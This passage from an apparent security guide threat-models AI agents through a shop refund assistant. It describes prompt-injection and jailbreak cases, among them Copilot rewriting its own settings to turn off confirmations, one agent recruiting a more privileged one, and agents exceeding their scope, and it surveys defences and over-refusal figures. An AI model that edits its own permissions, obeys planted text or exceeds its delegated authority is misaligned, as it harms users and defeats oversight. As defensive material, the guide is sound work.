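They also summarise two studies that give some idea of the scale. One examined 1,899 open-source tool servers and found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. The other, MCPTox, ran 1,312 malicious test cases against 20 agents, using real tools from 45 servers. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most susceptible, with attacks succeeding 72.8% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. Both models are old by now, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. A model can also fail to carry out an instruction without refusing it, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean that every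 other attack succeeded.

These studies describe a general weakness that no single patch would remove. A team can at least read the descriptions before connecting a server. It should read them again whenever they change, because the server's operator could replace a harmless description after the team has approved it.

### An agent that edits its own permissions

The first step of the procedure is to determine what the tool will do, and the answer can change if the agent can edit its own settings. This happened with GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a report by one of the people who found the vulnerability, explains that Copilot's agent mode could create and change files in a project without asking the developer, and that it wrote the changes to disk immediately. One of those files held a setting that turned off all requests for confirmation.

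An attacker had to get text into something Copilot would read, such as a source file, a web page or a tool's result, and the developer then had to use Copilot on it. The injected text made Copilot change the setting, after which Copilot could run commands on the developer's computer without approval. The setting was experimental but present in the ordinary version of the editor, and the attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux.

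The demonstration ended by opening the computer's calculator. Shostack explains that this is traditional on Windows because it is harmless and proves that something much worse is possible. The finder then had Copilot download malware and connect the computer to a remote control server. A version with invisible instructions also worked, but much less reliably, and models often refused it.

The finder reported the vulnerability on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking the issue and fixed it in August. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) rates the severity 7.8 out of 10 and notes that the attack requires user action. It lists the affected product as Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12, although Embrace The Red demonstrated the attack in VS Code. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation in an assessment dated the day after the fix.

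Embrace The Red found other files that could have the same effect, including one that defines tasks for the editor to run. If a developer uses several agents that keep their settings in the project folder, one agent could also rewrite another's permissions.

Although the tool was officially allowed to edit only files in the project, its actual authority included everything Copilot could do once the confirmations were off. The team should therefore add to step 1 any permission the tool could give itself, then any further permissions those would make possible, and continue until it finds no new ones.

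The shop assistant can't currently edit the documents it consults. If the shop let it correct mistakes in the help pages, and one of those pages contained the refund policy, a stranger's email could lead the assistant to change that policy. The edit would look like routine maintenance, and the assistant would follow the new version in later conversations.

### A weak agent that instructs a stronger one

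Companies sometimes divide work among agents so that the one reading untrusted text has few permissions. This offers little protection if that agent can pass instructions to one with more permissions. AppOmni found this weakness in ServiceNow's Now Assist, where agents can discover one another and ask for help. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes the danger as a low-privileged agent recruiting a higher-privileged one to extract sensitive data.

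The Hacker News (2025) lists the conditions for the attack, most of which were default settings. The underlying model had to support discovery, as both models named in the article did. ServiceNow automatically put agents in the same team and made each one discoverable when it was published. The attacker also needed an agent designed to read text from someone other than its user. By planting instructions in that text, the attacker could turn a harmless task into a harmful one through the other agents on the team.

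The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protective features on. AppOmni recommends configuration changes, such as requiring supervision for powerful agents, turning off the setting that lets them act unsupervised, and keeping agents with different duties in separate teams. It also recommends monitoring, which it sells.

Suppose the shop splits its assistant in two. A reading agent searches emails and has no refund tool, while a refund agent holds the credential and accepts requests from the reading agent. If the refund agent carries out whatever the reading agent requests, a stranger's email can still cause it to use the credential, but a table for the reading agent alone would show no authority over refunds. When the team assesses an agent, it has to include the authority of every other agent that will act on that agent's requests.

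It should also record whose name appears in the refund agent's log. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) notes that many agents inherit credentials from people or systems, which makes it hard to tell who was responsible for an action. If the log shows only that the reading agent asked for a refund, nobody can trace the request to the customer's conversation, let alone to the email.

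### An agent that exceeds its task without an attacker

The routes so far all start with somebody who wants the authority, but in incidents in 2026, agents exceeded their permitted scope with no outside attacker involved. The list of adversaries must therefore include the agent itself. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) includes this threat when it applies STRIDE to agents that trade or make payments. It defines elevation of privilege as an agent exceeding its delegated authority by using a permission it wasn't given, spending more than its budget or continuing after its time has run out.

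The shop's tables need one more row for each tool, with the agent program listed as the author. What the program may do depends on the customer's request. If she asks where her parcel is, it may read her order and answer her. The refund tool would still pay out up to $500 on any order if the model requested it. For that conversation, the difference between what the program may do and what it can do therefore includes all of the refund tool's authority, even when the prompt contains no deceptive text.

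## Deciding whether a jailbreak is an elevation of privilege

The routes in the previous section all end at a tool, but a jailbreak often produces only text that the model should have refused to write. Specialists disagree about whether that counts as elevation of privilege. The team needs an answer because a mislabelled problem can go to somebody who can't fix it.

### Two views of a refusal

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz write that bypassing a model's safety guardrails "constitutes privilege escalation". In their scheme, jailbreaking replaces gaining root access, which is full control of a machine. They don't argue for this at length, but a simple argument is that guardrails are meant to keep users from getting certain things from a model, so a user who gets them anyway has more than the provider meant to give.

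Their experiment applied the idea broadly, counting an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its intended scope, revealed its system prompt or generated prohibited content. An attacker could cause any of these without gaining control over another system.

The opposing view is that someone who jailbreaks a model breaks a policy but gains no authority, because he has the same account and the same tools as before. A provider trains a model until it tends to refuse certain requests. The refusal is learned behaviour, and no code checks who is asking or compares the request with a list of permissions.

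MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, divides jailbreaks by purpose. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* classes a jailbreak as defense evasion when the attacker wants information or harmful content, and as privilege escalation when the attacker wants the model to invoke tools or take actions. The full catalogue, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), defines privilege escalation as gaining higher-level permissions, which can be as narrow as permission to perform one function. It defines defense evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, which poorly describes a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear. Even so, it is sensible to divide jailbreaks by what the attacker gains.

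Much of the disagreement comes from treating a rule and its enforcement as the same thing. Suppose the shop's stockroom has a "Staff only" sign and no lock. A customer who walks in has gone where the shop doesn't allow him, even though nothing stopped him. A "No swearing" sign is just as easy to ignore, but it applies to everyone, and a customer who swears hasn't gained access to anything. A learned refusal can therefore represent an access rule, but not every refusal does.

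### A chatbot that swears

The customer who got the model to write a play about a foul-mouthed parrot broke a rule that applies equally to every user. She got text she could have written herself, and the shop's orders and refunds are as safe as before. This isn't elevation of privilege, but the team can record it as misuse, along with any embarrassment it might cause.

One reasonable objection is that an access rule can deny everybody. If no user may read a password file, somebody who reads it has still exceeded his rights. The objection is weak for swear words, which the system isn't guarding, but stronger for something like working malware, which the user might not have been able to get elsewhere. A provider that treats the ability to write malware as a protected resource could reasonably call that jailbreak elevation of privilege. For the shop it would still be misuse, because nobody gained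 authority over its systems.

### A refund rule in a prompt, then in code

Suppose the shop has added the ownership check. The system prompt also tells the assistant to refund an item only after the warehouse has received it back, but no code checks this. The buyer who kept the $80 item logs in, persuades the assistant to ignore the rule and gets a refund. Strictly speaking, this is direct prompt injection, but many people would call it a jailbreak.

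If a customer persuades a shop's AI model to refund an item he hasn't returned, that is elevation of privilege, because the shop's rules don't allow him that refund. But his persuasion doesn't give the refund tool any new authority. The tool would always have paid for unreturned items, and only the model's tendency to follow its prompt prevented this.

Written rules seem to make recent models less likely to take forbidden actions, although Shostack wonders whether telling a model not to do something might make it more likely to do it. In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), agents did office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer Astra, but didn't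 eliminate them.

OpenAI also tested whether users could override instructions from the system or the developer, and reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. But an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in 10,000 worked, an attacker limited to about 90 ordinary calls a day per account would need 111 days on average with one account, or just over a day with a hundred. The rate for the shop's assistant could be higher or lower, because OpenAI's automated attackers weren't trying to get refunds from it.

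Now suppose the dispatcher looks up the order in the warehouse's records and blocks the refund unless the item has arrived. The buyer types the same words and the model outputs the same refund request, but the shop doesn't pay. The assistant may falsely tell him that his refund is on its way. The jailbreak isn't elevation of privilege, because he still can't get the money.

The jailbreak is the same in both versions, but it is an elevation of privilege only in the first, where nothing outside the model enforces the rule. The dispatcher has to read the warehouse's record itself, because if it accepts a "returned" field that the model fills in, the rule still depends on the model.

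### A model sold in tiers

Some providers let vetted customers do things with a model that the public version refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI would open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version will review code for security flaws and patch them, but it refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. The model also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

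Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company's description of the two as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". TechSpot reports that Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 is for cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations that Anthropic has approved.

Anthropic explained, when describing the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5, that security professionals routinely develop exploits and run penetration tests, as do attackers. It wrote that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization, and that it expected to block these uses until it could better limit access to "known good actors". This is an access rule, even though a trained model and classifiers enforce it.

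Suppose Anthropic lets an approved security company develop exploits with Mythos 5.1, and a member of the public jailbreaks Fable 5.1 into doing the same. He has used an ability that the provider grants to some customers and withholds from him. This is elevation of privilege in the strict sense, because permission to use the ability depends on the user's identity. It remains so even if the refusal is only learned behaviour, since the provider uses the refusal to keep the public out of the vetted tier.

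The jailbreak is an elevation of privilege even though the attacker still can't log in to Mythos 5.1 and his own privileges arguably haven't changed. The Tymshare customer who overwrote the billing file never became an administrator either, but his attack counts because he got the compiler to do something he had no right to do.

A jailbreak may not give an attacker everything that vetted customers have. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes an earlier product, GPT-5.4-Cyber, as a separately fine-tuned version that refused less and could also analyse compiled programs. Jailbreaking the ordinary GPT-5.4 might have bypassed its refusals without adding the ability to analyse compiled programs. Where both tiers use the same model, as with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, only the safeguards separate them.

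People could also get into a restricted tier without a jailbreak. Somebody could use a vetted customer's stolen credential or pose as a security professional, which are both forms of spoofing. A vetted company could also connect its account to a public chatbot, which would then be a confused deputy because it would use the company's permission on behalf of every visitor. A team that builds on a restricted model should therefore list the provider's access rules alongside its own and check that its users meet them.

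| Case | Who may have it | What the person gains | Elevation of privilege? | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes prohibited text | Nobody | Text | No | The provider, with help from any filter the shop adds |
| A customer talks the assistant out of a refund rule in its prompt | Customers who have returned the item | A refund he isn't owed | Yes | The shop |
| The same customer meets the same rule in code | Customers who have returned the item | At most, a false promise | No | The shop has already fixed it |
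| A user jailbreaks a public model into a restricted ability | Vetted customers | The restricted ability | Yes | The provider |

### How well models resist

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI says in the system card that it built the fixed test set from prompts designed to break earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker model not used in Astra's training, so the result is some evidence that Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks.

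A refusal rate for single requests is also a poor measure of how well a model resists a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent. OpenAI has a separate test for persistence, which the model passes only if it resists every attempt. Neither test includes the classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside the public model, and those classifiers should make jailbreaks considerably harder.

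In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking four companies' safeguards. It looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning reusable methods that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyber attacks. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would need to spend over $14,000 to find one. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. Breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the areas tested, and $24 for cyber attacks alone. These figures assume an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI held back some attacks, so a high cost does not prove that a model is secure.

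*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports similarly wide differences between models. On 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. The figures come from Scale AI, a vendor rather than an independent institute.

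Open weights also limit the argument about tiers. MITRE counts changing a model's weights to remove its refusals as a form of jailbreak. Somebody who does this on his own computer has defeated the model's safeguards but hasn't elevated his privileges, because nobody else's access rule applies to the machine.

Strong refusals can also block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, and that OpenAI released a more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin. A product that depends on such requests could stop working for its honest users, so the team should also consider denial of service when it decides whether a jailbreak is an elevation of privilege.

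### Ownership and severity

If a user breaks into a restricted tier, only the provider can retrain the model or change its classifiers. The team can report the jailbreak but may not get a quick fix. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave says developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timelines and don't guarantee they will act. He leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers, so an ordinary customer would probably have less influence.

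The shop can fix the refund rule itself and shouldn't wait for a model that follows instructions better. Anthropic, for example, doesn't try to stop users from extracting its models' system prompts. The provider won't protect a refund rule that works only while customers don't know its wording.

Severity also depends on whose loss the team is measuring. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4. It considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond his existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily he can turn it into an attack, and how easily he can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to his existing tools rates 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but would rate 0 today because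 every scanner detects it.

Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has since released the first version of a shared framework for grading jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares it to the CVSS scale for software vulnerabilities.

These scales suit providers. Talking the shop assistant into a refund gives nobody a new hacking ability, so it would score 0 on Anthropic's scale, but it could cost the shop up to $500 an order. If a customer got the assistant to write a new exploit, it might cost the shop a few cents but be an emergency for the provider. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's scale has a different problem, which is that it gives a complete safety bypass the highest impact score, 5 out of 5, even if the chatbot has no tools.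 The shop should base its own rating on what the jailbreak lets somebody do in the shop's system.

### Recording the missing control

Teams often write "the system prompt forbids this" in the defences column and close the entry. Shostack advises treating prompt injection as a demonstration that controls have failed, and a rule that exists only in a prompt is a good example of such a control.

A better entry than "The assistant can be jailbroken" is "A customer can get a refund on an item he hasn't returned, because no code checks the warehouse's record." It includes the harm and the missing control, so the team can assign it to whoever maintains the dispatcher. The jailbreak entry would probably go to the provider, or to somebody who would add another sentence to the prompt.

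The shop should keep the rule in the prompt even after adding the check, because the assistant needs it to answer customers correctly, but the prompt doesn't count as the control. To test the control, a developer can send the dispatcher a refund request for an unreturned item without involving the model. If the refund goes through, the control is still missing, however hard the model is to jailbreak.

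## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

The dispatcher's warehouse check would block the refund even if an attacker could choose every word the model outputs. The team should start with controls like this one, which work regardless of what the model does. Approval by a person is less dependable because people get tired, and prompts and filters are weaker still because they rely on a model behaving as intended.

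Incident records also support limiting a model's authority first. For the 2026 edition of its list of risks to language-model applications, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity works on agent security, says the ranking and the incidents agreed most clearly on Excessive Agency, which is now third on the list.

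### Removing authority

If the shop deletes the refund tool, no email can make the assistant issue a refund. Customers would use the refund page on the website, which runs without a model. To keep some of the convenience, the shop could give the assistant a read-only tool that looks up whether an order qualifies and returns a link to that page. An attacker could still make the assistant give a wrong answer about a refund, but only a logged-in customer could request one on that page.

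The team can also offer different tools in different conversations, so that the refund tool isn't available when somebody asks about a parcel, but choosing the tools is difficult. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested a filter that used a model to pick the tools for a task before the agent started. With the filter, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer useful tasks than with their own method, because the filter either allowed a tool for every purpose or removed it. For example, a customer who wants her shoes refunded needs the refund tool, but once it is available, the agent could also use it to follow an email asking for a refund on someone else's order.

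The search tool also has too much authority. If it had returned only help pages and the logged-in customer's own emails, the buyer's email would never have reached the woman with the shoes. The shop would have to verify who sent each email, because anyone can forge a sender's address.

For the tools that remain, the shop can replace its service credentials with delegated ones. When a customer logs in, the front end obtains a credential that carries only her permissions and expires after perhaps 15 minutes. The dispatcher uses this credential for every tool, so the order database and the payment system can refuse requests for other people's orders even if the agent program has a bug. An attacker whose text reaches her conversation can still misuse her permissions. EchoLeak misused an employee's permissions in this way, since Copilot could read only what the employee could.

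Delegated credentials don't work when nobody is logged in. Suppose the shop wants the assistant to process returned parcels at two in the morning. The shop could store customers' credentials overnight, but then a thief could steal thousands at once. A separate service credential is safer if it covers only orders whose returns reached the warehouse that day, up to a total of perhaps $5,000. The night job shouldn't read customers' emails, because it has authority over many people's orders.

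### Checking each request in code

If the shop keeps the refund tool, the dispatcher can handle each request as follows:

1. It takes the account number from the front end and ignores any account number in the model's output.
2. It looks up the order and refuses if another customer placed it.
3. It reads the warehouse's record and refuses if the item hasn't arrived.
4. It works out the amount from the price paid, less any earlier refund, and ignores the amount the model requested.
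5. It holds the refund for an employee if the amount is over $100 or the account has already received $300 that month.
6. It records the refund and pays it in a way that prevents two simultaneous requests from both succeeding.

The limits in step 5 matter most when another check fails. If a mistake disabled steps 2 and 3, an email listing twenty $500 orders would put twenty requests in an employee's queue instead of costing the shop $10,000. But an honest customer who returns a $300 coat also has to wait for that employee.

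| Version of the refund tool | What a stranger's email could cause | What a dishonest customer could get |
|---|---|---|
| The current service credential | Refunds on any order, up to $500 each | The same |
| A tool that only files requests for an employee | A queue full of false requests | Whatever the employee approves |
| A delegated credential | Refunds on the orders of the customer in the conversation | Refunds on items he has kept |
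| A delegated credential and all six steps | Refunds that the shop already owes | A refund on a parcel with a brick in it, if the warehouse doesn't look inside |

Researchers can test checks like these without tricking a model. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a study of delegation between agents, inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The test covered 609 pairs of task and attack. Some attacks failed even with no defence, because the inserted call needed data that the agent hadn't yet retrieved. A team running such a test should therefore also run it without the check, to avoid crediting the check with those failures.

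### Planning before reading

The shop can write its refund rule in advance because the rule is the same for every customer. Rules for a general office assistant are harder to write, because emailing a stranger is correct if the user asked for it but may be a data leak if the instruction came from a web page. Several research systems therefore use the user's request to determine what the agent may do, before the agent reads anything else.

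One of these is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor, explains how CaMeL works. Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund the shoes she sent back, and says the order number is in Monday's email.

1. A planning model receives her request but none of the emails. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, to find the email, extract the order number and issue the refund.
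2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and extracts the order number. It can't call tools or send instructions to the planning model.
4. The interpreter stores the number with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before issuing the refund, the interpreter passes the request, its inputs and their tags to a policy written in code, which allows or denies it.

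When the woman with the shoes asks about returns, the plan contains only a search and an answer. The buyer's email can't add a refund because the interpreter runs only what is in the plan.

Willison had proposed separating the two models, but *CaMeLoT* points out that this may not stop an attacker from changing the data in a correctly planned call. If the search found a stranger's email instead of the customer's, the plan would still be right, but the refund would go to the wrong order. CaMeL's tags let the shop prevent this with a rule that order numbers for refunds must come from the customer or the order database.

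The usual benchmark for these systems is AgentDojo, which gives agents simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, and plants an attacker's instructions in the tools' results. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a comparison in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, while SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's published code, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

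Any fixed plan is likely to make an agent somewhat less useful. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that committing to a sequence of actions before reading untrusted data sacrifices the flexibility that makes agents useful. For example, if a customer asks the assistant to do whatever the returns page requires, nobody can write the plan without reading the page.

The choice of Python is another weakness. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), features such as exceptions and reflection (a program's ability to inspect itself) make plans hard to analyse before they run and prevent strong guarantees about where data goes. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events, to verify plans in advance. For example, a rule could require the assistant to read the warehouse's record before it requests a refund.

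TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), enforces its restrictions through a programming language's type system and lets one agent plan and act in an ordinary loop. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked all but one injection. In that case, a user asked to book hotel A, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for hotel B in A's reviews. The agent booked A but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of B as a successful attack. The policy allowed public reviews to reach the user, so the result reflects the benchmark's scoring more than a weakness in the defence. Even so, controls on tools don't stop planted text from appearing in an answer.

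Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found a more serious gap. Their attack contains no instructions. The attacker formats part of an email's body to look like a separate record, such as a second email from a trusted sender, and the model misreads it as one. A strict parser would treat the text as part of the body, but models often misread even imperfect imitations. Against leading agent defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, whereas this attack succeeded up to 50% of the time. These defences mostly separate instructions from data, but not trusted data from untrusted data.

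In the shop, a stranger's email could contain a fake message from the customer that gives somebody else's order number. The ownership check would still refuse the refund, because it uses the account number from the front end.

### A policy for each task

Shi and colleagues' Progent system checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy, without changing the agent's design. The policy is a list of rules about tool names and inputs. If a customer asks for a refund on order 4417, the policy might allow the assistant to read and refund that order. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

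A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has retrieved anything. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *P*′ the proposed policy. A solver, which is a program that settles questions in formal logic, checks whether:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent automatically applies a policy change if the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. A malicious email might trick the model into proposing a new permission, but the permission wouldn't take effect unless somebody approved it or the team had set Progent to approve such changes automatically.

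With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The agents completed about as many useful tasks as before. These results assume a careless user who approves every change. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

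*SecureClaw* reports that Progent completed 59 of 97 AgentDojo tasks when not under attack, twice as many as CaMeL. It also reports 20 more successful attacks on Progent than on SecureClaw, so at least 3% of the 629 attacks on Progent succeeded. For an office assistant, completing twice as many tasks may justify that risk, but a bank might prefer CaMeL.

Progent and CaMeL both treat the user's request as trustworthy, which is a poor assumption for the shop. If the buyer who kept his $80 item asks for a refund, Progent may write a policy that allows it, and CaMeL may include it in the plan. The dispatcher still needs to check who placed the order and whether the item came back. Progent's rules can't replace these checks because they examine only the tool's name and inputs.

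Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a planted review that persuades an agent to recommend one seller's shoes over another's. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that a malicious tool result could cause a policy update to loosen the restrictions. The solver detects such a change, but an inattentive approver could still accept it.

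### Isolating code

The shop assistant can't run code, and the shop should avoid adding that ability. If the shop wants the assistant to write programs that analyse orders, it should run them in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. The sandbox could be a disposable virtual machine with a copy of the necessary data, limits on time and memory, and no credentials or network connection. Its settings must be stored outside it. Otherwise, the assistant could loosen its own restrictions, as Copilot did when it turned off its requests for confirmation.

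Choi and colleagues show why coding agents need a sandbox. They posted a GitHub issue comment that appeared to come from a project maintainer, and it led Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run malicious commands. A sandbox could have kept those commands away from the developer's other files and credentials, though it wouldn't have stopped them from running.

A sandbox doesn't help when the agent is allowed to take the harmful action. In another of their attacks, a faked tool response made an agent accept a malicious code change without reviewing it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives a similar example, in which a sandbox permits email and an injected prompt makes the agent send out private data in a plausible message. The team therefore has to check individual requests as well as isolate the program.

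### Asking a person

Either the customer or an employee could confirm a refund, and they would catch different attackers. If the customer has to press a button, a stranger's email can't cause a refund without her noticing, but a dishonest customer will press it. An employee who sees the warehouse's record can catch the dishonest customer.

The shop's code should build the confirmation message from the order database and show the item, the amount and the account that will receive the money. If the model writes the message, an attacker can influence what the person reads.

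People also stop reading carefully if they have to approve too much. Suppose customers request 200 refunds a day and an employee needs two minutes for each. She would spend nearly seven hours on approvals. If the dispatcher handles the routine cases and sends her only the 20 largest, she needs 40 minutes.

There is little direct evidence on how much security suffers when people approve requests unread, a habit Huang and colleagues described, but Shi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Only 6% of Progent's policy changes needed approval, and careful human review reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 1.0% to zero. Approval made little difference because the rules had already blocked nearly all the attacks. The first policy alone, without later changes, reduced attack success to 2.5%. This suggests that approval fatigue does less damage when other controls leave little to approve.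 It doesn't show how well tired employees would judge requests after reviewing many others.

Some models ask for confirmation even without an added control. *Learning to Inject* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, and suggests training models to do this for sensitive operations. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on the same model succeeded under the default prompt, but the model often put off financial tasks when the instructions were incomplete. To test their defence properly, the researchers had to tell the model to act without asking. A model that asks more questions may therefore look more secure partly because it does less.

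Attacks also succeed less often when the user's request is specific. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open-ended banking tasks, but 13.9% on fully specified ones. When a customer tells the assistant to sort out her return, it could ask which item she means and whether she wants a refund or an exchange.

### The Agent Control Standard

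A company that uses agents from several suppliers has to add its checks to each one separately. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) defines common places to put these checks. Its developers published version 0.1.0 in May 2026, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced in September that they had donated the standard to the project.

The Agent Control Standard's launch statement describes hooks, which are points where outside code can intervene. An agent platform triggers a hook when the agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. A policy then returns a verdict of allow, deny or modify before the action takes effect. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) lists two more verdicts, ask and defer. Fogel works at Pillar Security, a founding contributor to the standard.

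For a refund, the hook would pass the tool's name, the order number and the customer's identity to the shop's policy. The policy could deny the refund, reduce it to what the customer paid, or refer it to an employee.

The standard's other two parts define how to record agents' actions in formats that existing security software can read, and how to keep a live inventory of each agent's models and tools. Such an inventory could reveal agents that came with a product but that nobody meant to use, such as the ones AppOmni found in ServiceNow.

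The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* emphasises that the same controls should work across different agent frameworks, but how well this works depends on which parts of the standard each supplier implements. According to Fogel, only a small core is mandatory, so a buyer should ask which hooks a product supports. OWASP's closely related *Agent Observability Standard* lets a policy change or deny a tool call, but a policy can only deny a retrieval from a knowledge base, not change it. The shop could then withhold a suspicious email from the model but couldn't remove just the suspicious paragraph.

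The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is still young. A copy of its README lists an agent with working deny and modify support under a planned version 3. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so buyers should check which ACS a supplier means.

A common hook doesn't guarantee that the policy behind it is correct. If the shop's policy doesn't compare account numbers, it will allow a refund on somebody else's order. If the standard's "Guardian Agent", the component that gives verdicts, is itself a language model, an attacker may be able to trick it too.

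### Prompts, training and filters

The remaining controls try to stop the model from being manipulated. Delimiters, hardened prompts, classifiers and training on examples of attacks often do well in tests that use a fixed set of attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attackers who adapt. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated candidate texts, scored the results and improved the best ones. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The table shows the automated results for defences against prompt injection in agents.

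| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text with delimiters and tells the model how to treat it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Over 90% |
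| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Where the study compared people with the automated search, the search succeeded in 69% of the cases and the participants together succeeded in all of them.

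Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, for the classifiers, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger emailing the shop would get much less feedback, so he would probably succeed less often. They also used different tests for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is better than the others. Even so, a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

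*AutoDojo* later tested the PIGuard filter on a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which was much harder to attack. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even with no defence, and PIGuard reduced this to zero. But it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

Filters vary in how much useful work they block. *CT0* (2026) tested two versions of a guard model on AgentDojo with two fixed attacks. Without a guard, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks. With one version, 4 attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 13 ordinary tasks. With the other, 2 attacks succeeded and it completed 22. A simple text-matching rule blocked all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, down from 42 without a guard. An attacker who knew the rule could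 presumably have reworded the attack to get past it.

Filters are still worth using against careless attackers, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. The shop could screen incoming emails and hold suspicious ones for an employee to read. A false alarm would then delay one email instead of turning customers away.

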